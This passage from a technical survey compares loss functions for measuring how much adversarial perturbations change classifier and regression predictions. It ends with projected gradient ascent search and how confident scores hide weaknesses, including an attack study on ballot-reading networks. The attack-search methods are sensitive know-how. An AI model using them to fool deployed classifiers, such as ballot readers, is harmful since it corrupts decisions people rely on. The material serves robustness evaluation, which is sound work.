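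Jensen-Shannon divergence caps the ratios at 2, so case C can no longer score worse than case B, though it is still seven times as bad as case A. Rényi divergence can rank either B or C as worse, depending on its order. At order 2, the sum contains the ratio itself, not its logarithm, so class 2 in case C contributes $0.1 \times 1000 = 100$, whose logarithm is 4.6. At order ½, the same class matters much less and B is worst.

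With more than two classes, it also matters which classes gain the lost probability. Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks*, give the example of a picture of a green snake. An attack that changes the label to "green mamba" and one that changes it to "baseball" have the same 0-1 loss, although "green mamba" was the network's second choice and "baseball" was its 117th. They propose losses based on how highly the network ranked the new label on the clean picture. They decided against a fixed table of similar words because similarity depends on the picture. For one photograph of a toy poodle, the network's fifth choice was "seat belt".

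Losses on probabilities already capture some of this. In an invented example, the clean probabilities are 0.60 for snake, 0.39 for mamba and 0.01 for baseball. An attack that swaps the values for snake and mamba gives a total variation of 0.21 and a KL divergence of 0.09, while one that swaps snake and baseball gives 0.59 and 2.4. But if the clean model gives mamba and baseball the same probability, every loss in the table has the same value for both mistakes.

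Recent papers that use several of these losses together mostly study shifts that no attacker caused. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses total variation, KL, Rényi and Euclidean distance to track how sampling settings change a language model's output. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) compares KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence between CIFAR-10 predictions and the true labels. It finds that KL often gives wrong predictions a wider range of values, as expected, since KL has no upper limit.

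*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) presents a detector for attacks. It compares an input's internal feature vector, scaled to sum to 1, with a typical vector for each class. It finds the nearest class once by KL divergence and once by counting the entries that differ a lot, and raises an alarm if the two answers differ. On CIFAR-10, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of the attacks. Li and Shoukry describe KL divergence as sensitive to many small changes and the count as sensitive to a few large ones. They assume in their proof that no entry changes by more than 3/16 of its value, which excludes case C, where the probability of class 2 falls by 99.9% and this single change produces the whole divergence.

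### Pinsker's inequality

Although the losses rank the cases differently, a small KL divergence does guarantee a small total variation. Pinsker's inequality, in the form with the ½ in the definition of total variation, is

$$\text{TV}(p, q) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped, and the smaller of the two divergences gives the tighter bound.

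| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total variation | 0.100 | 0.390 | 0.100 |
| Limit from KL, clean to perturbed | 0.100 | 0.479 | 0.546 |
| Limit from KL, perturbed to clean | 0.100 | 0.767 | 0.229 |

The limit is almost exact in case A, where the probabilities stay near one half, and loose in case C.

A limit on total variation can in turn prove that the top label did not change. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) shows that the label stays the same if the clean margin is more than twice the total variation. No class's probability can rise or fall by more than the total variation, so the gap between the top class and any rival shrinks by at most twice that amount. In case B, the KL divergence from clean to perturbed limits total variation to 0.479. Twice that is 0.958, which is less than the clean margin of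 0.98, so the label cannot have changed. In case C, the same divergence gives a limit of 0.546, and twice that is more than the margin of 0.80, so it does not rule out a change. The reversed divergence does, because it gives a limit of 0.229, and twice that is about 0.46.

The square root in Pinsker's inequality is necessary because KL divergence shrinks faster than total variation. Shi and colleagues show that for a small perturbation $\delta$ it grows with the square of the perturbation. With a factor of ½ that their formula omits, the approximation is

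$$\text{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x + \delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F_x\, \delta,$$

where $F_x$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the class probabilities respond to each small change in the input. Halving a small perturbation therefore roughly halves the total variation and quarters the KL divergence.

*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines the shift in a language model's output with an unspecified divergence, naming total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon as options. It then assumes that a change in the expected loss is at most some constant times the divergence. For the 0-1 loss, the constant is 1 with total variation, but no constant works with KL divergence, because the ratio of total variation to KL divergence keeps growing as the shift shrinks. When two classes are about equally likely,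 that ratio is 5 at a total variation of 0.10 and 50 at a total variation of 0.01.

Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. Sason (2015), in *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, points out that two distributions can be as close as one likes in total variation and still have an infinite KL divergence. Moving (0.999, 0.001) to (1, 0) is an example. For a finite list of classes with no zero probabilities in $q$, he proves a limit that depends on the smallest of them, $q_{\min}$:

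$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \leq \ln\left(1 + \frac{2\,\text{TV}(p,q)^2}{q_{\min}}\right)$$

In case C, the smallest perturbed probability is 0.0001, and the limit on the KL divergence is 5.3. The limit on the reversed KL divergence uses the smallest clean probability, 0.10, instead and is 0.18. An evaluator who reports only a small total variation therefore tells readers very little about the KL divergence, unless the model also keeps every probability well above zero.

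### Randomised classifiers

Some defences add fresh random noise to every input, so the same picture can receive different labels on different runs. The output of such a classifier is a probability distribution over labels, and the 0-1 loss no longer has an obvious meaning. If the loss were 1 whenever the clean and perturbed distributions differed, a change of one in a million in a label's probability would count as a complete failure.

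Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, propose three criteria for choosing a replacement loss. It should fit the task, guarantee when small that many other losses are also small, and be practical to compute. They conclude that total variation fits classification best but is hard to compute, and that Rényi divergence does best on the other two criteria.

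Total variation is a suitable loss because it directly extends the 0-1 loss to random classifiers. Suppose we run the classifier 100 times on the clean input and 100 times on the perturbed input, get labels in the expected proportions, and pair the runs across inputs so that as many pairs as possible agree. Total variation is the fraction of pairs that disagree, which is 0.10 in case A. If the classifier is not random, either every pair agrees or none does, so total variation equals the ordinary 0-1 loss. Total variation also limits how much the error rate can rise, because the probability of any event, including a wrong label, changes by at most the total variation.

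The case for Rényi divergence begins with its strength. Pinot and colleagues prove that a limit on it implies limits on total variation and several other standard distances. The reverse does not hold, as case C shows with a total variation of 0.10 and a Rényi divergence of 4.6 at order 2. It is also easy to compute for common kinds of noise. If the defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, and the attacker has a Euclidean limit of $\epsilon$, the Rényi divergence between the two noisy pictures is at most

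$$\frac{\alpha\, \epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The network cannot increase the divergence when it processes the noisy picture (this follows from the data processing inequality), so the limit also applies to the final labels, however complicated the network is.

Their objection to total variation has since become weaker. The data processing inequality also holds for total variation, and in their 2021 paper Pinot and colleagues compute its exact value for Gaussian noise, which gives a limit of

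$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ both 0.5, this is 0.383. Going through the KL divergence, which is at most 0.5 here, the sharper version of Pinsker's inequality in the 2019 paper gives 0.487. The direct route therefore guarantees that accuracy falls by at most 38 points, and the detour guarantees only 49.

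The 2019 paper also has a limit on the rise in error that uses Rényi divergence without converting it to total variation:

$$1 - e^{-r}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-H}\big]$$

Here $r$ is the largest possible divergence, $H$ is the entropy of the clean prediction (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. This limit is above zero even when the attacker does nothing, because the proof counts disagreements between two independent random labels, which occur even when the input is the same. For example, if every clean prediction is (0.90, 0.10) and $r$ is 0, the limit on the rise in error is still 28 points.

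For Gaussian noise, total variation is the better choice because it fits the task and is no harder to compute. Rényi divergence is still useful for types of noise that have no such formula. Pinot and colleagues describe the choice of the most appropriate divergence as an open question.

### Matching the loss to the user

A user who acts only on the top label needs the 0-1 loss, perhaps with the drop in margin to show how close the label came to changing. Many users instead act when a probability crosses a threshold. For example, if class 2 is a disease, a doctor might order a further test whenever its probability is above some level $c$. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows that $c/(1-c)$ should equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a missed case. A doctor for whom a missed case is 49 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore test when the probability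 is above 2%. The 0-1 loss is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad and the threshold is 50%.

The table gives the average extra loss per patient caused by the attack, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1, assuming the clean probabilities are right.

| Threshold | Cost of a missed case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
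| 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In case C, the probability of disease falls from 10% to 0.01%. The doctor with a 2% threshold skips the test and misses the disease in a tenth of such patients, for an average loss of 4.9. Testing them all would have given an average loss of 0.9 from false alarms. The doctor with a 20% threshold would not have tested at either probability. Each of the three cases is the worst for one of these doctors, so an evaluator who knows the threshold should measure harm by the extra loss at that threshold.

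If the threshold is unknown, or the model serves many users with different thresholds, the evaluator can average over them. With two classes, total variation is the share of all thresholds between 0 and 1 at which the decision changes. Squared error and KL divergence are averages of the extra cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the corresponding results for losses against the true label: squared error weights all thresholds equally, and log loss (cross-entropy) weights a threshold $c$ by $1/(c(1-c))$. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the general form to a 1989 theorem by Schervish. If the clean probabilities are right, the same weights carry over to the gap, and up to a constant factor,

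$$\text{SE}(p,q) \propto \int_0^1 \text{extra cost at } c \;\, dc, \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int_0^1 \text{extra cost at } c \;\, \frac{dc}{c(1-c)},$$

where the costs of a false alarm and a missed case are $c$ and $1-c$. The weight at a threshold of 0.1% is about 250 times the weight at 50%. Case C changes decisions only at thresholds between 0.01% and 10%, which is why it is the worst case under KL divergence and a minor one under squared error. KL divergence therefore suits users who must react to small chances of something very bad, and squared error suits a group whose thresholds are spread evenly.

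Other users put the probabilities into a calculation. For a hospital planner who adds them up to forecast the number of cases, the absolute change in each probability matters. For 1,000 patients like those in case B, the forecast rises from 10 cases to 400, and for 1,000 like those in case C, it falls from 100 to 0.1. Total variation is proportional to these errors.

KL divergence from clean to perturbed is the right measure for a gambler who divides the whole stake between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, because it is exactly the loss in average log wealth per bet when the clean probabilities are correct. Over a long series of bets in case C, using the perturbed probabilities instead of the clean ones would multiply the gambler's final wealth by about 0.55 for every bet, because the rare outcome wipes out nearly everything each time it occurs. If class 1 really had a probability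 of 99.99%, however, the attack would have made the gambler richer, and no loss that compares only $p$ and $q$ can distinguish the two situations.

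## Loss functions for numerical predictions

Many models predict a number instead of a class. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) gives the example of a surveyor whose model values houses partly by their distance from a railway station. The model values a house 1 km away at £500,000 and an identical house 4 km away at considerably less, so the owner of the more distant house has a reason to understate the distance. The prediction gap is the loss between the model's valuations at the true and stated distances. Calculating it doesn't require knowing what the house would sell for.

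When a model predicts a number, such as a valuation, the measured harm of an attack depends on how the loss function scores the change in the prediction. There is no label to flip, so there is no natural point at which the attack succeeds.

### The largest gap of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. When the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the clean input cancels out of the difference:

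$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) = w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, the strongest attack moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the prediction, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe. Each coordinate then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the prediction, so the largest movement is $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

For weights (3, −1) and a limit of 0.1 per coordinate, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The prediction rises by $3 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and the opposite changes lower it by 0.4.

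Other distance limits require a different measure of the weights. In general, the largest change in the prediction from a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon \|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest change from a perturbation of size 1. The table shows this formula applied to the same weights.

| Limit of 0.1 on | Dual norm | Best perturbation | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
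| Each coordinate | 3 + 1 = 4 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 |
| Euclidean length | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 | (0.095, −0.032) | 0.316 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | 3 | (0.1, 0) | 0.3 |

The formula does not include the clean input, so the largest possible change in a linear model's prediction is the same for every input. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) uses the same formula to determine whether an attacker can reach a particular value. The attacker can reach any value within $\epsilon \|w\|_*$ of the clean prediction. If each coordinate can change by at most 0.1, the attacker in the example can raise the prediction by 0.3 but not by 0.5.

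### What the loss does with the movement

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst squared error of a linear model is

$$\big(|e| + \epsilon \|w\|_*\big)^2,$$

where $e$ is the difference between the clean prediction and the true outcome. The two parts add up because the attacker pushes the prediction away from the outcome. Writing $g$ for the movement $\epsilon \|w\|_*$, the squared excess loss is

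$$(|e| + g)^2 - e^2 = 2|e|g + g^2.$$

The next table gives the worst excess loss for a movement of 0.4. It includes two other losses discussed in *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024). The Huber loss is half the squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it, so a few very large errors do not dominate an average. The ε-insensitive loss is zero for errors up to a set tolerance, and for larger errors it is the amount by which the absolute error exceeds that tolerance.

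| Loss | Clean prediction exact | Off by 0.5 | Off by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| ε-insensitive, tolerance 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The attacker moved the prediction by 0.4 in every column. The absolute excess loss is also 0.4. Only 0.16 of the squared excess loss of 1.76 comes from the movement alone. The other 1.60 is $2 \times 2 \times 0.4$, and it would be zero if the clean prediction had been exact.

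The prediction gap therefore measures what the attacker did to the prediction. It takes the clean prediction as its reference, so whatever the true outcome, it equals the figure in the "exact" column, which is 0.4 under absolute loss and 0.16 under squared loss. The 1.76 measures how much the attack harmed a user whose losses grow with the square of the error. Such users exist, but a developer who compares two models by their squared excess loss is partly comparing how accurate they were before the attack.

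Absolute excess loss equals the prediction gap only when the attack moves the prediction away from the outcome. If a prediction is 0.2 too high and the attack lowers it by 0.4, it ends up 0.2 too low. The absolute excess loss is then zero, although the prediction gap is 0.4.

Evaluators who have only squared errors can better estimate how far predictions moved by taking square roots before subtracting, as Ribeiro and colleagues do. For a prediction that was off by 2, this gives $\sqrt{5.76} - \sqrt{4} = 0.4$. The method is less exact for averages. If half the clean predictions are exact and half are off by 2, the same movement of 0.4 raises the mean squared error from 2 to 2.96, but the difference between the roots is 0.31. For a linear model, this difference never exceeds the true movement.

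Class labels have a simple rule that the error on perturbed inputs is at most the clean error plus the share of changed predictions. Squared loss has a similar rule, but the gap needs a multiplier that depends on the range of the outcomes. If all outcomes and predictions lie between $-B$ and $B$, then

$$(f(x') - y)^2 - (f(x) - y)^2 = \big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\big(f(x') + f(x) - 2y\big) \leq 4B\,|f(x') - f(x)|.$$

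Mao and colleagues base a family of training losses on this inequality but give the multiplier as $3B$, which is too small. With $B = 1$, a clean prediction of 0.9, a perturbed prediction of 1 and an outcome of −1, the squared error rises by 0.39, while $3B$ times the gap is 0.30.

### An attacker who does not know the outcome

Identical houses can sell for different prices, so even a perfect model, one that always predicts the average outcome $f^*(x)$ for inputs like $x$, will be off in most individual cases. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, remove this noise by comparing the perturbed prediction with $f^*(x)$ instead of the outcome:

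$$R_q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} |f(x') - f^*(x)|^q\Big]$$

They call this the adversarial $L_q$ risk. Setting $q = 1$ gives the absolute loss and $q = 2$ the squared loss, while for $q = \infty$ they use the largest error over all inputs. The average is over both the inputs and the random training data. The loss compares the perturbed prediction with the true value at the clean input, as in the corrupted-instance definition for labels, so even the perfect model has a positive risk wherever $f^*$ changes within the allowed set.

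Using $f^*(x)$ as the reference amounts to assuming an attacker who does not know the outcome. For any choice of $x'$, the squared error averaged over the possible outcomes is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(f(x') - y)^2\big] = \big(f(x') - f^*(x)\big)^2 + \text{variance of the noise}.$$

The attacker cannot influence the variance, so maximising the squared distance from $f^*(x)$ is the same as maximising the average squared error over the possible outcomes. An attacker who knew the outcome would instead maximise the error against that one value.

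Suppose that the linear model with weights (3, −1) is perfect, and that noise puts each outcome either 2 above or 2 below the prediction with equal probability. An attacker who knows the outcome always pushes the prediction away from it, which raises the squared error from 4 to 5.76. An attacker who does not know the outcome pushes the prediction toward it half the time, so the average squared error is $(5.76 + 2.56)/2 = 4.16$. The second attacker's excess loss is 0.16, which equals the adversarial $L_2$ risk. The first attacker's is 1.76, so knowing the outcome makes the attacker eleven times as harmful.

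Peng and Yang argue that their assumption is more common in practice, since usually neither side has seen the outcome. The homeowner, for example, does not know what the house will sell for. But the attacker still needs to know $f^*$, or have a good estimate of it, to find the worst perturbation.

### Splitting the risk into error and gap

For squared loss, the adversarial risk is closely related to the prediction gap. Let $C$ be the model's average squared distance from $f^*$ on clean inputs, and let $G$ be the average worst-case prediction gap:

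$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f^*(x))^2\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} (f(x') - f(x))^2\Big]$$

Apart from a constant for the noise, $C + G$ is what the training method TRADES minimises when it uses squared loss and gives both parts equal weight. Peng and Yang prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(C + G) \;\leq\; R_2 \;\leq\; 2(C + G).$$

The upper limit follows from writing the difference $f(x') - f^*(x)$ as the sum of the change the attacker causes, $f(x') - f(x)$, and the model's error on the clean input, $f(x) - f^*(x)$. The square of this sum is at most twice the sum of the two squares.

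The lower bound combines two inequalities. The attacker may leave the input unchanged, so $R_2 \geq C$. Also, $f^*(x)$ must differ from either the lowest or the highest prediction in the allowed set by at least half the range between them. The clean prediction lies within that range and cannot move by more than its full width, so $R_2 \geq G/4$. Adding one fifth of the first inequality to four fifths of the second gives $R_2 \geq (C + G)/5$.

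Neither constant can be improved. If the clean prediction is 0.4 too high and the attacker can raise it by another 0.4, the risk is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, exactly twice $C + G = 0.16 + 0.16$. If the clean prediction is instead 1 too low and the attacker can only raise it, by up to 2, the perturbed prediction ranges from 1 too low to 1 too high. The risk is then 1, while $C + G = 1 + 4 = 5$.

In that last case the risk would also be 1 without any attacker, even though the attacker can move the prediction by 2. The inequality guarantees that the risk is close to zero only when the clean predictions are accurate and the gap is small. An evaluator can't use it to calculate the gap from the risk. The model with the higher risk is certain to have the higher $C + G$ only if its risk is more than ten times the other's, so the inequality can't reliably rank models either.

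### How much an attack slows learning

Peng and Yang also determine how fast the risk can fall as the training data grows. Their result is a minimax rate, meaning the rate achieved by the best possible method on the true functions that are hardest for it. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input values, each between 0 and 1, and $r$ the greatest Euclidean distance the attacker can move an input. The smoothness of $f^*$ is $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the function has a limited slope, and larger values mean that its slope also changes smoothly. Up to constant factors, the best achievable risk is

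$$r^{\,q \min(1, \beta)} \;+\; n^{-q\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

The term with $n$ is the usual error from learning with limited data. The term with $r$ is the amount by which $f^*$ itself can change across the perturbations available to the attacker. More data does not reduce this term, because the model receives only $x'$, which could have come from different nearby values of $x$.

The attack makes no difference to the rate until the two terms are equal. The critical attack size is

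$$r = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)} \ \text{ for } \beta \geq 1, \qquad r = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)} \ \text{ for } \beta \leq 1.$$

With four input values, $\beta = 2$ and squared loss, the rate is $r^2 + n^{-1/2}$. If we ignore the unknown constants, 10,000 examples give a learning term of 0.01, and an attack of size 0.05 adds only 0.0025. With a million examples, the learning term is 0.001, so the same attack accounts for most of the risk. The critical size falls from 0.1 to 0.03. The attack adds the same amount of risk in both cases, but its share grows because the larger training set shrinks the learning term.

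To reach this rate, Peng and Yang fit a separate polynomial in each small region of the input space, using data from a neighbourhood at least about as wide as the attacker's reach. Ordinary accuracy would not be enough, which they illustrate with a model that is wrong only at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points. A random clean input is almost never one of these points, so the ordinary risk is unaffected, but an attacker with even a tiny reach can always move the input to one.

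### Models that fit noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, including the noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study the consequences of fitting the data exactly. A model that does so is wrong at every training point by that point's noise. This can be harmless on clean inputs, because the model may follow a good smooth curve almost everywhere and jump to the noisy values only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. Earlier work proved that some exact-fitting models learn at the best possible rate.

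An attacker can move an input to a training point, which adds a third term to the best achievable squared risk. This term is the largest squared noise among the training points within reach, averaged over inputs. When few training points are within reach, the term is proportional to $nr^d$, which is roughly the number of points within reach.

For example, if a model has two input values, its training points are spread evenly, and an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.01, the attacker can reach a square with sides of 0.02. With 1,000 training examples, the square contains 0.4 training points on average and has a 33% chance of containing at least one. With 10,000 examples, the average is 4 and the chance is 98%. More data therefore makes the model easier to attack, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Once most inputs have a training point within reach, the risk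 stops falling towards zero. As more points are added, the risk grows with the logarithm of their number because the attacker can pick the noisiest point within reach. Eventually, a model that always predicts zero does better.

The critical attack size also shrinks, from 0.025 to about 0.00000006 with one input value, $\beta = 2$ and 10,000 examples. With four input values it falls only from 0.1 to 0.03, because the training points are further apart. These limits apply to any architecture that fits the training outcomes exactly. Unless attacks are extremely small, a model can avoid the extra term only if it is free to miss those outcomes by about as much as the largest noise in the sample.

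In a simulation, Peng and Yang fitted 80 noisy examples of the curve $x^3 - x$ for $x$ between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared distance from the true curve over 100 runs.

| Method | Fit to the noisy data | No attack | Input moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths out the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, pulled towards the data | Within 0.3 at every point | 0.072 | 0.489 |
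| Local polynomial with a spiked kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Neural network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The two methods in the upper rows are equally accurate on clean inputs because they differ only at the training points. For another curve and a limit of 0.1, increasing the data from 80 to 300 examples reduced the local polynomial's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the spiked kernel's from 1.233 to 2.246.

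They also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, its squared error on clean test inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an attack of up to 0.1 per input, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The last figure has a standard error of 1.2, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The test measures error against the actual fuel economy, so it assumes that the attacker knows the outcome, which the theory does not assume.

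### Predictions with a mean and a spread

Some models predict a whole probability distribution for the outcome. A Bayesian predictive model does this by keeping many plausible sets of weights and combining their predictions. The spread of the combined distribution reflects both noise in the outcomes and uncertainty about the weights.

KL divergence accounts for changes in both the mean and the spread of a prediction, while a loss that compares only the means ignores the spread. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$ and means $g$ apart, the KL divergence is $g^2 / (2s^2)$. If the mean shifts by 0.4, the divergence is 0.08 when $s$ is 1 and 8 when $s$ is 0.1, so the same shift gives a larger loss when the model is more certain.

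If the attack doubles the standard deviation without changing the mean, the gap between the means is zero, but the KL divergence from clean to perturbed is 0.32. The probability of an outcome more than two original standard deviations above the mean rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, which would matter to an engineer worried about overloads.

Arce and colleagues tested two attacks on Bayesian linear models. One pushes the predicted mean towards twice the average outcome in the training data. The other pushes the whole predicted distribution towards one with double the mean and four times the variance. The table gives the root mean squared error against true outcomes for the first attack, and the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed distributions for the second. The limits on perturbation size are Euclidean distances.

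| Data | Error, no attack | Error, limit 0.2 | Error, limit 0.5 | KL, limit 0.2 | KL, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 | 1.30 | 7.55 |
| Heating load of buildings | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 | 0.47 | 2.98 |
| California house prices | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 | 2.85 | 11.35 |

Only the KL columns measure the gap between clean and perturbed predictions. The rise in error understates how far the attack on the mean moved the predictions. For wine at a limit of 0.2, the typical distance from the attacker's target fell from 5.94 to 4.07, so the attack must have moved the predictions by at least 1.87, but the error rose by only 1.14, from 0.90 to 2.04. The rise is smaller because this attacker pushes every prediction upwards regardless of the outcome, which corrects some predictions that were too low. The squared clean error and the squared movement then roughly add,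 which gives an error of $\sqrt{0.90^2 + 1.87^2} = 2.08$, close to the measured 2.04.

For house prices, the error hardly changes between the two limits because the weaker attack already brings the mean within 0.36 of the target. An attacker who wants a particular value stops there, so these errors don't show how far the attack could have moved the predictions.

Arce and colleagues also attacked a small Bayesian neural network in a hypothetical case where a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. With a limit of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability that a wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

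The spread was harder to change than the mean when the model had plenty of data. With 700 training examples and unrelated inputs, nearly all the spread in a linear model comes from noise, which the attacker cannot change through the inputs. With only 10 examples, the attacker could increase the spread by moving inputs away from the training data, but not enough to quadruple the variance.

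## Searching for the perturbation that makes the gap largest

For a linear model, a short formula gives the largest change an attacker can make to a prediction. Deep networks have no such formula, and even a small image has too many allowed perturbations to check one by one. An evaluator who has the clean input therefore has to search for a perturbation that makes the gap as large as possible.

A search gives only a lower bound:

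$$\text{largest gap found} \;\leq\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

A search that finds a large gap proves that the gap is at least that large. A search that finds nothing proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. (Proving that the gap is small requires a certificate.)

### Projected gradient ascent

The standard search is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call PGD, for projected gradient descent. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each input value increased slightly. The model's weights stay fixed. Under a largest-change limit, the steps are:

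1. Start at the clean input or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Run the model on the current input $x'$ and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Raise every value with a positive gradient by a fixed step $\eta$, and lower every value with a negative gradient by the same amount.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than $\epsilon$ from its clean value returns to the limit, and any colour value outside the range 0 to 1 returns to the end of that range.
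5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often 20 to 100, and keep the input with the largest loss.

If $P$ is the projection, each round computes

$$x'_{k+1} = P\Big(x'_k + \eta\, \text{sign}\, \nabla_{x'}\, \ell\big(f(x), f(x'_k)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a two-class model computes a score from two inputs with weights (3, −1), and the probability of class 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. The clean score is 0.3, so class 1 has a probability of 57.4%. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1 and searches, with a step size of 0.04, for the change that maximises the KL divergence from the clean prediction.

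| Round | Perturbation | Score | Probability of class 1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.02, 0.05) | 0.31 | 57.7% | 0.00001 |
| 1 | (0.06, 0.01) | 0.47 | 61.5% | 0.0035 |
| 2 | (0.10, −0.03) | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.0130 |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.07) | 0.67 | 66.2% | 0.0163 |
| 4 | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.0191 |

In round 3, the first input would have moved to 0.14, but the projection returned it to 0.10. The same happened to the second input in round 4.

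The random start is essential here. If $p$ and $q$ are the clean and perturbed probabilities of class 1, the gradient of the KL divergence is $(q - p)$ times the weights. At the clean input, $q$ equals $p$, so the gradient is zero and a search started there never moves. The gradient is also zero there for any smooth loss that is never negative and is zero for identical predictions, because the clean input minimizes such a loss. A small random offset is enough to get the search moving, since the size of each step does not depend on the size of the gradient.

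The starting point also affects where the search ends. The one in the table happened to raise the score slightly, so the search kept raising it and the label never changed. A starting point that lowered the score would have led to (−0.10, 0.10), where class 1 has a probability of 47.5% and the label flips. The KL divergence there is 0.0198, so the first search also did not find the perturbation that maximizes its own loss.

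Evaluators repeat the search from many random starts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 57.4% accuracy under a standard attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy only to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 random starts got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images.

### Choosing what to maximise

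The search can use a different loss from the one the evaluator reports. The 0-1 loss can't guide a gradient-based search, because its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Searches usually use cross-entropy against the true label, but an evaluator who wants the prediction gap can replace the true label with the model's prediction on the clean input. In the example, this search needs no random start. The gradient at the clean input already points towards a lower probability for class 1, so the search goes straight to the perturbation that flips the label.

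A margin loss works on the scores that a network computes just before it turns them into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the score of the reference label, the margin loss is

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

which rises above zero exactly when another class overtakes the label.

| Objective | Gradient at the clean input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against a label | Usually not zero | Goes flat when the model is nearly certain |
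| KL from the clean prediction | Zero | Needs a random start, and also goes flat when the model is nearly certain |
| Margin | Usually not zero | Ignores attacks that make the model more confident in the same label |

The margin loss suits an evaluator who wants to count changed labels. It would miss case C from the comparison of class losses, where the attack raised a probability from 90% to 99.99%, because this widens the margin. An evaluator interested in KL divergence should therefore also run a search that maximises KL divergence, then score every perturbed input from both searches with the loss that matters to the user.

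### How confidence hides a weakness

A network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. When one score is far above the rest, its probability is almost 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero. The label may still be easy to change, but the gradient is too small to guide the search.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, traced this in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one picture, the two scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the second class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The computer rounded this to zero, so the gradient became exactly zero. For a similar picture, the scores were 18.5 and −18.1, and the probability was about $10^{-16}$. The search uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could continue despite the tiny probability.

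They attacked one type of network with both objectives. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pictures, all classified correctly before the attacks, that the network still classified correctly afterward.

| Limit | Trained with ambiguous marks: cross-entropy | Margin | Trained on clear marks only: cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
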